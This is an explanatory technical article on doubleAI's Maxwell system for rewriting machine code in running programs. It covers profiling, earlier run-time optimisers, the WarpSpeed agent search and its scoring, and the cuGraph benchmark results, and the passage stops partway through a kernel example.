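# Maxwell, doubleAI's system for rewriting programs while they run

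## What doubleAI released and how programs normally reach the processor

Maxwell is an AI system from the Israeli company doubleAI that speeds up computer programs by replacing their machine code, the instructions a processor executes, while the programs are running. doubleAI announced it on 19 October 2026 in a press release titled "doubleAI Unveils The First AI That Lives Inside Running Code" and opened it for early access the same day. *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published the story an hour earlier. The company calls Maxwell a "code execution model", its own term for an AI system that improves programs as they run rather than writing them.

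Early access is, roughly, by application. Globes' *Amnon Shashua’s doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026) describes the offer as being for software developers, and WATTBA's *AI-model Maxwell maakt bestaande software sneller terwijl die draait*, a Dutch news item, describes a first group of users who can sign up. As far as public announcements show, no general release had followed by early December 2026. The only hint of wider access is in doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), a post of 11 November about running the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose closing section is headed "Coming to OpenRouter". OpenRouter is a service through which developers send requests to many companies' language models. A listing there would let the public use a model that Maxwell had made faster, but not use Maxwell on their own programs.

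According to doubleAI's product website, *Maxwell*, the system observes a program as it runs, rewrites the binary (the file of machine code) to fit that exact machine and the data passing through it, and formally proves each change equivalent to the original. The source code, the program as people wrote it, does not change. It works on CPUs and GPUs, the two main kinds of processor. The company says Maxwell has made data pipelines run 38 times faster and the computations inside AI models run a little over four times faster. doubleAI plans to charge customers a share of what they save.

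With a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, a person asks for a change in ordinary language, the agent edits the source code, and somebody can read the edit and reject it before it reaches a user. Maxwell starts from the behaviour of the running program, without a request for a particular change, and produces machine code, which few programmers ever read. Constantin notes that these changes get no human review. Amnon Shashua, doubleAI's chief executive, described the contrast to Globes as "AI that works for the machine, rather than for the programmer", though the programmer's employer still pays for the machine and is responsible for its mistakes. The word "first" in the press release is somewhat overstated. Globes points out that optimisers which adjust code at run time already existed, and the engines that run Java and JavaScript have compiled code during execution for decades. If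 doubleAI's description is right, it adds an AI system that devises the faster code and a proof that comes with it.

### From source code to machine code

Programmers write source code, in which a single line might mean "for each price in the list, add it to the total". A processor executes much simpler instructions, such as copying a value from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), adding the values in two registers, or jumping back to an earlier instruction if the list has not ended. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions the processor can execute. It checks the code against the rules of the language, rearranges the work where that makes it more efficient, and writes the resulting instructions to a file called a binary. The developer usually compiles the program once, and every customer gets the same binary.

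The compiler has the text of the program, often the type of every value, and the family of processors that the binary must run on. From these it can compute constants in advance and drop calculations whose results the program never uses. It has no access to facts that emerge only when the program runs, such as whether a list will hold ten prices or ten million, whether most of them are zero, or which of two branches the program will take nearly every time. The compiler must therefore produce instructions that give the right answer in every permitted case, which often makes them slower.

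The same problem applies to hardware. All ordinary 64-bit PC and server processors of the Intel and AMD type have instructions that add four pairs of 32-bit numbers at once, and some models can add sixteen. A vendor who wants one binary to run everywhere will tend to use the four-pair instructions, which leave part of a more capable chip idle. Developers can compile separately for each processor, ship several versions of a routine and have the program pick one at start-up, or give the compiler a record of earlier runs. All of these take effort, and they help only to the extent that developers correctly guessed their customers' machines and data.

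Both recorded demonstrations on doubleAI's site use scripts in Python, the language of most data analysis and AI work. The standard version of Python normally runs a script through an interpreter rather than compiling the whole program to machine code. The interpreter, itself a compiled program, carries out the script step by step and passes the heavy arithmetic to precompiled libraries. The claim to speed up a Python program "without changing a line" is plausible because the machine code that runs is in the interpreter and the libraries, where someone can replace it without changing the script.

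### CPUs, GPUs and kernels

The CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. It has from a few to a few hundred cores, each of which follows its own sequence of instructions and copes well with programs that branch often. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit neural networks, because these consist largely of multiplications of big tables of numbers. GPUs now do most of the world's AI computing.

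The main program still runs on the CPU and sends the GPU one piece of work after another. Each piece is a kernel, a small program for a single computation such as multiplying two tables. (An operating system's kernel is something different.) The GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads, each handling part of the data. In doubleAI's advertising, an "AI inference kernel" is a kernel used to produce a trained model's answers.

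GPUs have compilers too, but these leave the hardest decisions to the kernel's programmer. On Nvidia's chips, threads run in groups of 32, known as warps. If threads in the same warp take different branches, the hardware runs the branches one after another while much of the warp sits idle. Memory is harder to manage. When one kernel writes a result to the GPU's main memory and the next reads it back, the round trip can take longer than the arithmetic, so an engineer may merge the two kernels. But the merged kernel needs more registers per thread, and if it uses too many, the chip can run fewer threads at a time and the gain disappears. Schweiger (2026), in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*, describes this work as a set of trade-offs with no single correct solution. A choice that suits one chip may also be wrong for its successor.

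Few people are good at optimising GPU code. In a March 2026 press release, doubleAI said that only a few thousand truly optimised kernels were publicly available for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. The company chose the field partly because of this scarcity.

### The company and its aim

doubleAI dates from late 2023 and has its base in Tel Aviv. Schweiger names two founders, Shashua and the chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz. A company photograph that Constantin reproduces has a caption with six co-founders, adding Yoav Levine, Or Sharir, Noam Wies and Gal Beniamini. Shashua is best known for Mobileye, the driver-assistance company that he led through a stock-market listing, a sale to Intel and a second listing. In July 2026 he announced that he would hand over as its chief executive. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) put this down to his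 wish to concentrate on the new company, where, according to people familiar with his plans, progress was slower than he had intended.

In March doubleAI reported that it had recently raised $200 million in a round led jointly by the venture firms Lightspeed and Bessemer, with Nvidia among the other investors. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) reports that by December doubleAI had raised over $220 million in total and was last valued at $1 billion. Nvidia's investment is a little odd, because Nvidia sells GPUs and doubleAI promises its customers that they will need fewer of them. doubleAI's first two large comparisons also tested its own code against Nvidia's.

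doubleAI says it aims to build "artificial expert intelligence", meaning AI systems that reliably outdo human experts in fields where expertise is scarce and slow to acquire. It contrasts this with artificial general intelligence, which would match people in every field. Shashua argued for the narrower goal, as Schweiger reported in March, by saying that AI's successes in mathematical olympiads and programming contests depended on plentiful training data, answers that are easy to check, and short chains of reasoning, and that AI fails if even one of these is missing. GPU kernels lack all three. In doubleAI's own test, the leading coding agents produced faulty code in about 40% of kernel tasks.

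Part of this argument quickly became outdated. In the December interview with Globes, Shashua praised Anthropic's model Claude for proving a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation, and called the work "extraordinary out-of-the-box thinking". Claude is a general model, and its proof, which fills a 70-page article, took a long chain of reasoning. Kernels may still be a special case, because there are few examples and a wrong kernel can look right. But the 40% figure describes the agents of early 2026, so it doesn't measure the gap between Maxwell and today's coding agents.

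### From WarpSpeed to Maxwell

Maxwell's earlier history is under the name WarpSpeed, a system doubleAI announced on 2 March 2026. WarpSpeed had rewritten every kernel in cuGraph, Nvidia's library for analysing networks of linked items, with an average speed-up of 3.6×. The company put the result on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as a replacement library that anyone can install. In May, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reported that the system beat the optimised baselines on 90% of a public set of kernel problems for Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia GPU. At the end of June, Gilead (2026) wrote in Hebrew for Globes that the company, which he called AA-I, would launch a new language model for developing code in the coming months. A July post covered pandas, the Python library for tables of data. Maxwell followed in October, about a week after doubleAI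 announced a solution to the longest path problem, a well-known open question in the mathematics of networks.

doubleAI's site now uses the name Maxwell instead of WarpSpeed in the titles of its spring results. Under the heading "Research behind Maxwell", it lists the cuGraph work as "doubleAI's Maxwell: Surpassing Expert-Written Kernels At Scale" and the May post as "Maxwell approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell", with the same figures as before, 3.6× and 90%. The two systems presumably share much of their machinery, but doubleAI describes Maxwell as changing code during a run under a formal proof, which does not fit the older work.

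The clearest example is the cuGraph library, which doubleAI prepared ahead of time and validated on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L4 and A10G. A user installs it before starting a program, and it then runs as ordinary compiled code. The kernels suit the chip, but doubleAI wrote them without seeing the user's data. In the March announcement, doubleAI described a method that generates difficult test inputs and judges whether the outputs are correct. This is weaker than formal proof, which doubleAI did not mention. The May result also came from work done in advance. According to doubleAI's summary, the system had searched for a day.

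Live rewriting is harder to do and harder to measure. Code prepared ahead of time can take a day or a month to find, and none of that time counts in the benchmark. A program that Maxwell rewrites during its run must first go at its old speed while the system gathers information. Say that a fraction *f* of the work is already complete when the faster code goes in, and that this code is *s* times as fast as the old. The speed-up over the whole run is then

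1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

even if observing, searching and proving cost nothing. With code four times as fast that arrives a quarter of the way through, the whole run gains a factor of about 2.3. For a service that runs for months *f* is close to zero and the difference hardly matters; for a script that takes a minute it may be most of the story. The risks differ as well. An engineer can test a new library for a week before putting it into service, and can refuse it. Nobody has that week when the code changes under a program already at work.

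Press coverage does not always distinguish Maxwell from WarpSpeed. In its December article, Globes describes doubleAI's first commercial product as a language model that helps graphics processors by writing more efficient code, which would describe WarpSpeed equally well.

The clearest public examples of live rewriting are two recorded demonstrations on doubleAI's site. One transcribes speech with the Whisper model on a GPU, and the other runs a network analysis on a CPU. Each shows the same script running in two terminals side by side on the same hardware. With Maxwell, the transcription finishes in less than half the original time and the network analysis in less than a third, with identical output. According to the company, Maxwell swaps in its proven code once it has enough data from the run, while the program keeps running. That would mean the swap happens during the recording, but it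 doesn't establish whether Maxwell found the faster code in those few seconds or earlier, with a similar script.

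## What can be learned by watching a program run

Maxwell starts by collecting the facts that a compiler lacks: where a running program spends its time, what data passes through it and how the hardware performs. Programmers call a record of these facts a profile. They have made profiles since the 1970s, and the results still regularly surprise the people who wrote the programs.

### What a profile contains

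The most basic measurement is the time spent in each function, a named piece of a program that does one job. If one function takes 80 of a program's 100 seconds, making it four times as fast cuts the whole run to 40 seconds. The same speedup to a function that takes 5 seconds saves less than 4 seconds. According to WATTBA, Maxwell looks for the parts of a program that take the most time.

A profile can also count how often the program takes each path at a branch. Suppose a function checks every record for errors and finds one in a million records. An optimizer can make the function faster by placing the instructions for a good record one after another and moving the error handling elsewhere. This layout suits a processor that fetches instructions in order and predicts which path each branch will take.

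The profile can also record values that recur in the program's data. For example, a currency converter may receive the same exchange rate all day, and an image model may receive only pictures of one size. It can record the type of each number and the shape of each array (its dimensions, such as 1,000 rows by 12 columns).

Other entries concern the hardware. A processor has caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. Fetching data from main memory instead can take around a hundred times as long as reading it from the fastest cache. Two loops with the same number of instructions can therefore run at very different speeds, and the reason is hard to see in the source code. On a GPU, idle time is often the most useful measurement. If the CPU needs five microseconds to send each kernel and the kernel runs for two, the GPU sits idle for three microseconds out of every five. Merging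 several kernels into one would speed up such a program, but a faster multiplication routine would not.

Measurement also fills gaps in the chip makers' manuals. A World Economic Forum article (2020) describes researchers who timed short sequences of instructions on real processors and trained a model, Ithemal, on the results. Intel's documentation ran to more than 3,000 pages, but one of the researchers, Charith Mendis, called it "neither error-free nor complete", partly because Intel keeps some details secret. Timings taken on the chip include the effects of those details.

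For a large service, the useful facts may concern the overall workload rather than individual instructions. In its November post on serving DeepSeek, doubleAI asks how many sessions run at once, what they are doing and how often they send another request. It says that under load an AI agent can spend half of each turn waiting for the first token (a word or piece of a word). A profile that measured only the speed of later tokens would leave out that wait.

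### Sampling and instrumentation

A sampling profiler interrupts the program at regular intervals, say 100 times a second, and records which instruction it had reached. After a minute it has 6,000 samples. A function that appears in 10% of them takes about 10% of the time, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 6,000), or roughly 0.4 percentage points. If each interruption lasts ten microseconds, the program loses a thousandth of its time. Processors also have built-in counters for events such as cache misses. A profiler can set a counter to interrupt the program at every 100,000th miss, and the samples point to the instructions responsible.

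Instrumentation means adding instructions to the program itself. It gives exact counts, and it can record values, such as the length of every array that a function receives. The slowdown depends on how often the added instructions run. Two nanoseconds on each of 100 million function calls a second would add a fifth to the running time, and would make small functions look slower than they are. Tools such as Valgrind, which are among the most extreme cases, can follow every memory access and simulate the cache, but doing so may slow a program twentyfold or more.

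Sampling adds little enough overhead to leave on all day, but it mostly shows where in the code the program is running. A system that fits code to data, as doubleAI says Maxwell does, also needs the values the code handles. The obvious compromise is to sample the whole program to find the few functions that matter, then instrument only those for a short time.

### A loop fitted to its data

Take a loop that adds two arrays, `a` and `b`, and puts the results in a third:

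`for i from 0 to n − 1: c[i] = a[i] + b[i]`

Suppose a programmer writes a function that adds two arrays of any length *n* and any type of number. In a simple implementation, the machine code checks on every pass through the loop whether it has reached the end and which kind of addition to use, since whole numbers and fractional numbers need different instructions. A profile might show ten thousand calls, all with arrays of sixteen 32-bit fractional numbers, on a chip that can add sixteen such pairs at once.

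| Work | General loop | Loop fitted to the observed data |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the position with the length | for every pair | one length test at the start |
| Find the number type and choose the addition | for every pair | one type test at the start |
| Read, add and write | sixteen times, one pair each | once, for all sixteen pairs |
| Advance the position and jump back | for every pair | never |

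At about ten instructions per pair, the general version executes about 160 instructions for sixteen pairs. The fitted version needs one instruction to read sixteen numbers, one to add the other sixteen and one to write the results. It also needs perhaps ten more for the tests at the start, which must include a check, not suggested by the profile, that `c` shares no memory with `a` or `b`. If it does, an early result in the original loop can overwrite a number that a later pass reads, and adding all the pairs at once would then give a different answer.

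The real gain would be smaller than these counts imply. Processors execute several instructions at a time and are good at predicting a branch that always goes the same way. A competent library author would also have moved the type check out of the loop already. NumPy, Python's main array library, checks the type before the loop starts.

Python and JavaScript programs often have far more to remove. To read a field such as `obj.a`, a simple implementation looks up the name "a" in a table attached to the object. According to *Objects, attributes, maps, oh my!* (Bernstein, 2026), each read done this way takes hundreds or thousands of processor instructions. Fast implementations group objects that have the same fields in the same order and store one layout for each group. If every object that has reached a given line so far had the same layout, the code for that line can shrink to one comparison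 and one read from a known position.

Making code faster by fitting it to particular data or hardware in this way is called specialisation. It relies on a profile, which only covers past calls. Even if ten thousand arrays have each held sixteen numbers, the next may hold seventeen, so the specialised code needs a guard, a check that sends unexpected cases back to the original code. Code can also be specialised more or less narrowly. Code for exactly sixteen numbers is the shortest, but code for any multiple of sixteen will need the original less often.

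### Earlier systems that used run-time facts

Engineers have used profiles for decades. In profile-guided optimisation, the developer compiles a version of the program with counters in it, runs that version on typical input, and then compiles the program again using the resulting profile. The compiler uses the counts of calls and branches to decide which functions to merge into their callers and how to lay out the code. All of this happens before release. The changes are modest, and the gains are commonly 10 or 20%. The profile is also less useful if the input doesn't resemble what the program handles in real use. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Painless and Efficient Scaling of Pandas Programs*, observe that many people test their pandas programs on small datasets and then have trouble with large ones in production. A profile from such a test would also mislead the compiler.

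Just-in-time compilers compile a program while it runs. The standard engines for Java and JavaScript start by interpreting the program, or by running quickly compiled code, and count how often each function and loop executes. When a function has run often enough, the engine recompiles it with more effort, using the types and branches observed so far. The new code can include the code of functions it calls, drop checks and avoid creating temporary objects. Billions of people use this live specialisation to real data when they browse the web. But each engine handles only the languages it was built for, and it has to compile quickly because the user is waiting. It therefore applies a fixed set of rules that its engineers wrote in advance.

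PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models, gained its present just-in-time compiler, `torch.compile`, in 2023. The first time a program calls a function that the developer has marked for compilation, the compiler traces the operations on arrays, notes their types and shapes, and produces kernels that may each do the work of several operations. If the program later uses an array of a different size, it compiles again, normally allowing that size to vary. It can make larger changes than are made in Java because it can reorganise a long stretch of a model, but it still follows rules. Singh and colleagues' system, LaFP, does something comparable for pandas. It delays operations on tables until the program needs the result, so that it can plan several together. To use it, the user changes one line of code and adds two.

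Dynamo is probably Maxwell's closest predecessor. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard built it around 2000 to speed up ordinary machine code without the source code or any help from the compiler. (PyTorch's compiler has a different component with the same name.) Dynamo interpreted the program's instructions and counted how often it reached the start of each loop. Once a count passed a threshold, Dynamo recorded the path the program took next, even across several functions, and made a straightened copy of it without the needless jumps and repeated reads. From then on the program ran the copy. Many programs compiled at a moderate optimisation setting became about as fast as versions compiled at the highest one. If a program took new paths so often that making copies took more time than it saved, Dynamo stopped and let the program run directly.

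A later research system, Ocolos (2022), worked without an interpreter. It sampled a running server program, computed a new layout that placed the most frequently run machine code together, and put that layout into the live process. This made the MySQL database up to 1.4 times as fast without changing the computation itself.

### Whether Maxwell is the first of its kind

doubleAI calls Maxwell the first code execution model. Since the company coined the term, the claim is hard to refute. If it means the first system to watch a running program and replace its machine code, it is about a quarter of a century late, and Globes was right to bring up the older run-time optimisers. The ambition is not unique to doubleAI either. Intel's *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming Provide Core Concepts for Research Advances* lists "adaptation", the evolution of software as hardware and other software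 change, among the three aims of its research.

Maxwell is not the only system that uses AI to produce faster code. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), published six weeks before Maxwell's launch, presents AI agents that generate and validate specialised kernels. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, mentions another system, Hyperstition's Hyperkernel, and asks whether machine-learning compilers are still necessary if agents can optimise models directly. The developers of one such compiler, TVM, had argued a few days earlier that compilers are still necessary because agents would otherwise have to rebuild the same tools repeatedly. Maxwell's closest rival may be the compiler in Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference*, which uses AI agents to keep models in live service tuned as traffic and chips change. Together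 AI offers this for AI inference, while doubleAI also offers Maxwell for data pipelines and other programs on CPUs.

None of these systems is known to combine machine code devised by an AI, a formal proof for every piece of it, and a swap into an arbitrary program that is already running. If "first" refers to that combination, it may well be right, provided that Maxwell works as described. The use of AI matters mainly for the size of the changes. Dynamo could straighten a path through a program but could not find a better method for the computation along it, as an AI system might. On its product site, doubleAI says that Maxwell rewrote the kernels of pandas from scratch, a far bigger change than any of the older run-time optimisers attempted. However, the company attributes the gain there to a fit with modern hardware and does not mention observing a user's program.

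### What doubleAI has disclosed about observation

Public sources give little detail about how Maxwell observes a running program. According to the product site, Maxwell reasons about hardware and data as well as code, and needs "enough runtime data" before a swap, but the site does not define that phrase. Globes reports that the new instructions arise from the activity of the software and hardware and the data flowing between them, and then "evolve over time", which suggests that observation continues after the first swap. A section of the November post on DeepSeek, titled "Maxwell adapts dynamically", likewise contrasts Maxwell with published results that engineers had tuned for one level of load at a time.

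The two recorded demonstrations put a rough limit on how many repetitions ran before Maxwell's faster code arrived. In one, a script repeats the same network analysis 15 times, which takes 61.44 seconds without Maxwell, or about 4.1 seconds per repetition. With Maxwell, all 15 take 17.50 seconds, so at most four can have run at the old speed. The other script makes 180 transcriptions from a cold start, and by the same reasoning fewer than half of them can have run on the old code. Both scripts repeat a single job, which is about the easiest thing to profile. Four repetitions may be plenty for observing such a program, but they leave very little time for searching and proving, so Maxwell may well have had some of the code ready.

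Neither the product site nor the launch coverage in Globes and Constantin states how much observation slows a program, or whether Maxwell uses sampling, instrumentation or both. A 2% slowdown from profiling would be trivial if Maxwell then doubled the program's speed, but if Maxwell found nothing to improve, the program would stay 2% slower until somebody turned the profiler off. Dynamo had a rule for when to withdraw, but doubleAI has not described one for Maxwell.

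The same sources leave open whether customers' data leave their machines. That depends largely on where the AI model runs. Running a large model on the customer's own processors would use up some of the computing power that Maxwell is supposed to save, so doubleAI may prefer to run it elsewhere. Maxwell would then have to send out at least some machine code and a profile. A profile of array lengths and number types, which would have been enough for the loop above, reveals little, but a profile of recurring values could contain prices, account numbers or medical results. A bank or a hospital would want its contract to specify which kinds of data could leave its machines before it let Maxwell observe anything.

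## How the system searches for faster code

A profile shows which code is worth speeding up, but not how to rewrite it. doubleAI's fullest account of how its software finds faster code is about WarpSpeed, and appears in the technical post that accompanied the cuGraph results in March 2026. According to that post, WarpSpeed runs many AI agents in parallel, each a language model that can write code, compile it, run it and read the results. The agents use several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and one of doubleAI's own with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An orchestrator decides which of their attempts to continue, combine or abandon. Schweiger thought the system was closer to an advanced search algorithm than to a language model that answers in one go, and that seems right.

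### Why one attempt is not enough

Suppose a kernel involves six design decisions, such as how to lay out the data in memory and how many threads to put in a group, with five options for each. That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If compiling, checking and timing each one takes ten seconds, a single GPU needs about 43 hours to try them all. Engineers have long used tuning programs to search these combinations, usually with shortcuts, but such programs cover only the options their authors thought of. A language model can propose others, such as a different algorithm, and can sometimes rule out a whole group of combinations by analyzing the code.

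Language models also make mistakes, and the more decisions a task takes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. To deal with this, doubleAI uses a method it calls Diligent Learning, which its March press release describes as an efficient way to search "the space of ideas". Any search of this kind takes fewer tries if the model can check each decision before making the next. Suppose a kernel takes *d* decisions in a row and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the model writes the whole kernel in one go, it succeeds with probability *p*ᵈ and needs 1/*p*ᵈ attempts on average. If it checks each decision and goes back when the check fails, it needs an average of *d*/*p* tries at single decisions. With ten decisions and even odds on each, that is 20 tries at single decisions, compared with 1,024 attempts at the whole kernel.

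Many decisions in a kernel can't be judged one at a time. A new memory layout may slow the kernel down until someone rearranges the threads to suit it, and only the two changes together make it faster. A search that discarded every slower version would never find that combination. WarpSpeed therefore has to keep working on some unpromising attempts for a while, which takes computing time, and this is much of the reason for having an orchestrator.

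### Forking, merging and rewinding

The orchestrator has three main operations. It can fork an attempt, so that two agents start from the same code and pursue different ideas. It can merge two attempts, for example by taking the memory layout from one and the division of work among threads from the other. Merging doesn't always help, because two good ideas may need the same registers. It can also rewind an attempt to an earlier point.

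Ordinary rewinding, such as restoring yesterday's version of a file, has a drawback for a language model. The model works from its context, the text in front of it, which includes a record of what it has tried. If the system restores both the old code and the old context, the model is back exactly where it went wrong and may well make the same choice again. If the system restores only the code, the context fills up with hours of failed patches, and models tend to keep patching an approach they have already started.

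When WarpSpeed rewinds an agent to an earlier point, it passes along what the agent learned. For example, an agent might merge two kernels into one and find, after a long effort, that the result needs too many registers. The system returns the agent to the point before the merge, with a clean context and a short account of what happened. The agent can then try a partial merge, or leave the kernels separate and look for savings elsewhere, without having to rediscover the register problem.

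A recorded lesson helps only if it is true. If a bug made a merged kernel slow, the agent might record that merging doesn't help here, and every later attempt from that point would inherit the error. Running several branches that don't share all their lessons gives some protection.

Whether a language model is the right thing to put in charge of such a search is a fair question, since computer scientists have good formulas for the job. A well-known family of them, upper confidence bounds or UCB, gives each branch its average result so far plus a bonus such as

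c × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of attempts overall, *n* the number on that branch, and c a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The search then continues the branch with the highest total. A branch that has had few attempts gets a large bonus, so that the search doesn't give up on it too early.

*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) compared a language-model controller with a UCB-style search in another agent system for writing GPU kernels. An archive outside the model holds every correct kernel for a problem and the sequence of attempts that led to it. The model reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on or asks for a new design, and gives each agent one direction to pursue. In equal time, this controller beat the UCB-style search on 35 of 38 problems. Dumoulin attributes the advantage to its producing 2.4 times as many correct attempts. The result is therefore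 good evidence for letting a model run the search, but it doesn't show that the model is better at choosing promising branches. It also comes from a different system than doubleAI's. doubleAI's headline results are for WarpSpeed as a whole, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the orchestrator, the rewinding or the company's own model.

doubleAI also expects its searches to improve its models. The March press release describes a "flywheel" in which better checking of candidates yields better training data, which yields stronger agents, which in turn help to build better checks. The idea is reasonable, and AI companies have trained models on their own verified answers for some time. But the release has no figures for how much one turn of the wheel adds.

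### Local rewrites and the score that guides them

Once the agents have settled on a design, WarpSpeed finishes with smaller changes. It profiles the kernel on the GPU, finds what is slowing it down, and rewrites only that part. If threads are waiting for memory, for example, the rewrite might fetch the next piece of data while the kernel is still doing arithmetic on the current one. WarpSpeed then checks and times the new version and compares its score with the old one's.

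This goes further than compilers' profile-guided optimisation, but the profile comes from benchmark inputs on doubleAI's machines, not from a user's program.

A kernel seldom gets faster on every input by the same amount, so the system needs one number to rank versions by. WarpSpeed uses a shifted mean log speed-up. The usual form of such a score, for *n* test inputs, is

score = (1/*n*) × Σ ln((old time + *c*) / (new time + *c*))

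where *c*, the shift, is a small fixed amount of time.

The logarithm makes gains and losses count equally. If a version is four times as fast on one input and four times as slow on another, the plain average of the two speed-ups, 4 and 0.25, is 2.125, which makes the version look much faster overall. The average of the logarithms is zero, which more sensibly treats the version as no faster or slower overall.

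The shift handles very short runs. Suppose the original kernel takes 0.02 milliseconds on a small graph (a network of linked items) and 100 milliseconds on a large one, and the search finds two candidates.

| | Small graph | Large graph | Score without shift | Score with a shift of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 ms | 100 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 0.02 ms | 50 ms | 0.35 | 0.34 |
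| Candidate B | 0.005 ms | 100 ms | 0.69 | 0.01 |

With the shift, A wins. Without it, B would win easily, although B saves only 0.015 milliseconds and A saves 50. The shift also keeps the search from favoring differences of a few microseconds, which are hard to measure and may consist mostly of the time it takes to start a kernel.

B would still save more time for a program that handles the small graph more than about 3,300 times for every large one. A fixed score can't account for this, because the person who chose the test inputs and the shift has already decided what matters. If Maxwell observes running programs as described, it would have an advantage over the older system here, because the profile of a customer's program shows how often each kind of input comes up, and the search could weight its score to match.

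The score also depends on the accuracy of the timings. Two runs of the same kernel rarely take exactly the same time, because the chip's clock speed changes with temperature and other work competes for memory. If single timings vary by 3%, it takes about 160 timings of each version to establish a 1% improvement with reasonable confidence (three standard errors). A search that tries many candidates also tends to pick those whose timings came out fast by chance. Among a thousand versions that are all exactly as fast as the original, each timed to within a standard error of 1%, the best will typically look about 3% faster. A system that kept building on such winners would report steady progress even though its code was getting no faster. Timing each winner again from scratch corrects for this.

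Dumoulin ran into the same limit. More than a thousand agents worked at once, but the search was held back by how fast the system could make reliable measurements. A single "warm restart" fix raised the rate of evaluations 3.6-fold. So running many agents in parallel may matter less than managing the queue for the GPUs well.

### The cuGraph experiment

cuGraph contains dozens of graph algorithms, and the same algorithm often needs different code when, say, the links carry weights. WarpSpeed produced 192 kernel configurations for each of the three types of GPU, or 576 in all. doubleAI then timed its versions against Nvidia's on six benchmark graphs.

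Every algorithm tested ran faster, 55% of them more than twice as fast and 18% more than ten times as fast. The press release doesn't specify which kind of average the overall 3.6× is, but it is probably the geometric mean, which is the usual choice for speed-ups and the more cautious one. It also follows from averaging logarithms, as the score does. With 18% of the algorithms gaining at least 10×, another 37% at least 2× and the rest running at least slightly faster, the ordinary average can't be lower than 2.99×. For it to be 3.6×, nearly every algorithm would have to be close to the bottom of its band, and the top group could average no more than about 13×. The geometric mean could be as low as 1.96×, so a value of 3.6× is compatible with a much wider range of results.

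Neither average predicts what a particular user would gain, since that depends on how much of the user's running time each kernel takes up.

doubleAI presents the result as a victory over human experts, who had tuned the library for about ten years. That is partly fair. Nvidia's engineers are as good at this as anyone, and gains above 10× in their own code are startling. But they were doing a different job. Nvidia maintains one library that must run on many chips and that people must be able to read, correct and extend. Writing separate code for each configuration on each GPU is an obvious way to make it faster, and a human team would hesitate to do so because somebody would have to look after 576 kernels. If an AI system can produce them cheaply, that is a large practical advantage. It would be an advantage in labour as much as in expertise, though, and the 3.6× doesn't separate the two.

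Six graphs is also a small sample, because a graph's shape greatly affects the speed of these algorithms. In a road network, each junction has a handful of links and the longest routes run through thousands of junctions, while in a social network a few accounts have millions of links and nearly everybody is a few steps from everybody else. A kernel that gives each node one thread does well on road networks but badly on social networks, where one thread works through a million links while other threads wait. If the graphs that guided the search were also among the six in the final comparison, some of the gain may be specific to those graphs. All three GPUs are also from generations before Blackwell, and Nvidia may have been putting its own effort into newer chips.

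### How the coding agents did

doubleAI set the same kind of task to three general coding agents. Claude Code produced correct code in 56% of cases, OpenAI's Codex in 59% and Google's Gemini CLI in 22%. The rounded figure of 40% in the press release fits the first two well enough, but not Gemini CLI, which got 78% wrong. All three ran on models of early 2026 that their makers have since replaced.

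These correctness rates don't measure speed, and the candidates were not all checked the same way. The agents used cuGraph's own test suite, while WarpSpeed used doubleAI's much stricter verifiers, the components that accept or reject a candidate. Good verifiers raise the share of correct answers even if the agent is no better at writing kernels, because it can discard its failures and try again. An agent that is right 56% of the time would end up with a correct kernel 91% of the time if it had a perfect verifier and three independent attempts. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Still, a good part of the gap between the agents and WarpSpeed may come from WarpSpeed's ability to detect wrong kernels.

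Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models, and WarpSpeed also uses one of them. The gap between 56% and a complete working library must therefore come largely from what doubleAI built around the models and from its own trillion-parameter model. This fits the company's argument that scale alone would not solve the problem. It also means that a competitor with a decent orchestrator and verifiers could catch up fairly quickly. Some may already have, judging by Dumoulin, whose agents start from a plain definition of each problem with no example kernels.

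### One kernel in detail

The kernel for weakly connected components best illustrates the kind of change WarpSpeed finds. Two nodes of a graph belong to the same weakly connected component if some chain of links joins them, whichever way the links point. A bank might use these components to find groups of accounts that have passed money among themselves.

In the common parallel method, each node stores the number of a "parent" node in its group, and at the start each node is its own parent. For each link, a thread follows the parents up from both ends to the top nodes. If the top nodes differ, the thread puts the one with the higher number under the other, which merges the two groups. Threads also replace the parent of each node they pass with a node further up, to keep the chains short. At the end, all nodes with the same top node form one component.

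With thousands of threads running, two may attempt to change the same node's parent at once. The standard precaution is an atomic write, an instruction that reads and changes a memory location without letting another thread access it in between. Atomic writes are slow on a GPU. When many threads target the same location, the hardware must process them one at a time, and in a graph with one giant component, nearly every thread ends up at the same few nodes near the top.

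WarpSpeed's version drops atomic writes, so threads can overwrite each other's updates. In most programs that would be a serious bug. If two threads each add a deposit to the same bank balance without precautions, one deposit can vanish. Here, overwriting does no harm. Suppose node 9 has parent 7, whose parent is 4, whose parent is 1. One thread has followed the chain as far as 4 and writes 4 as the parent of 9, while another has reached 1 and writes 1. Whichever write lands last, node 9 still leads to 1, either directly or through 4. At worst, a later thread takes an extra step.

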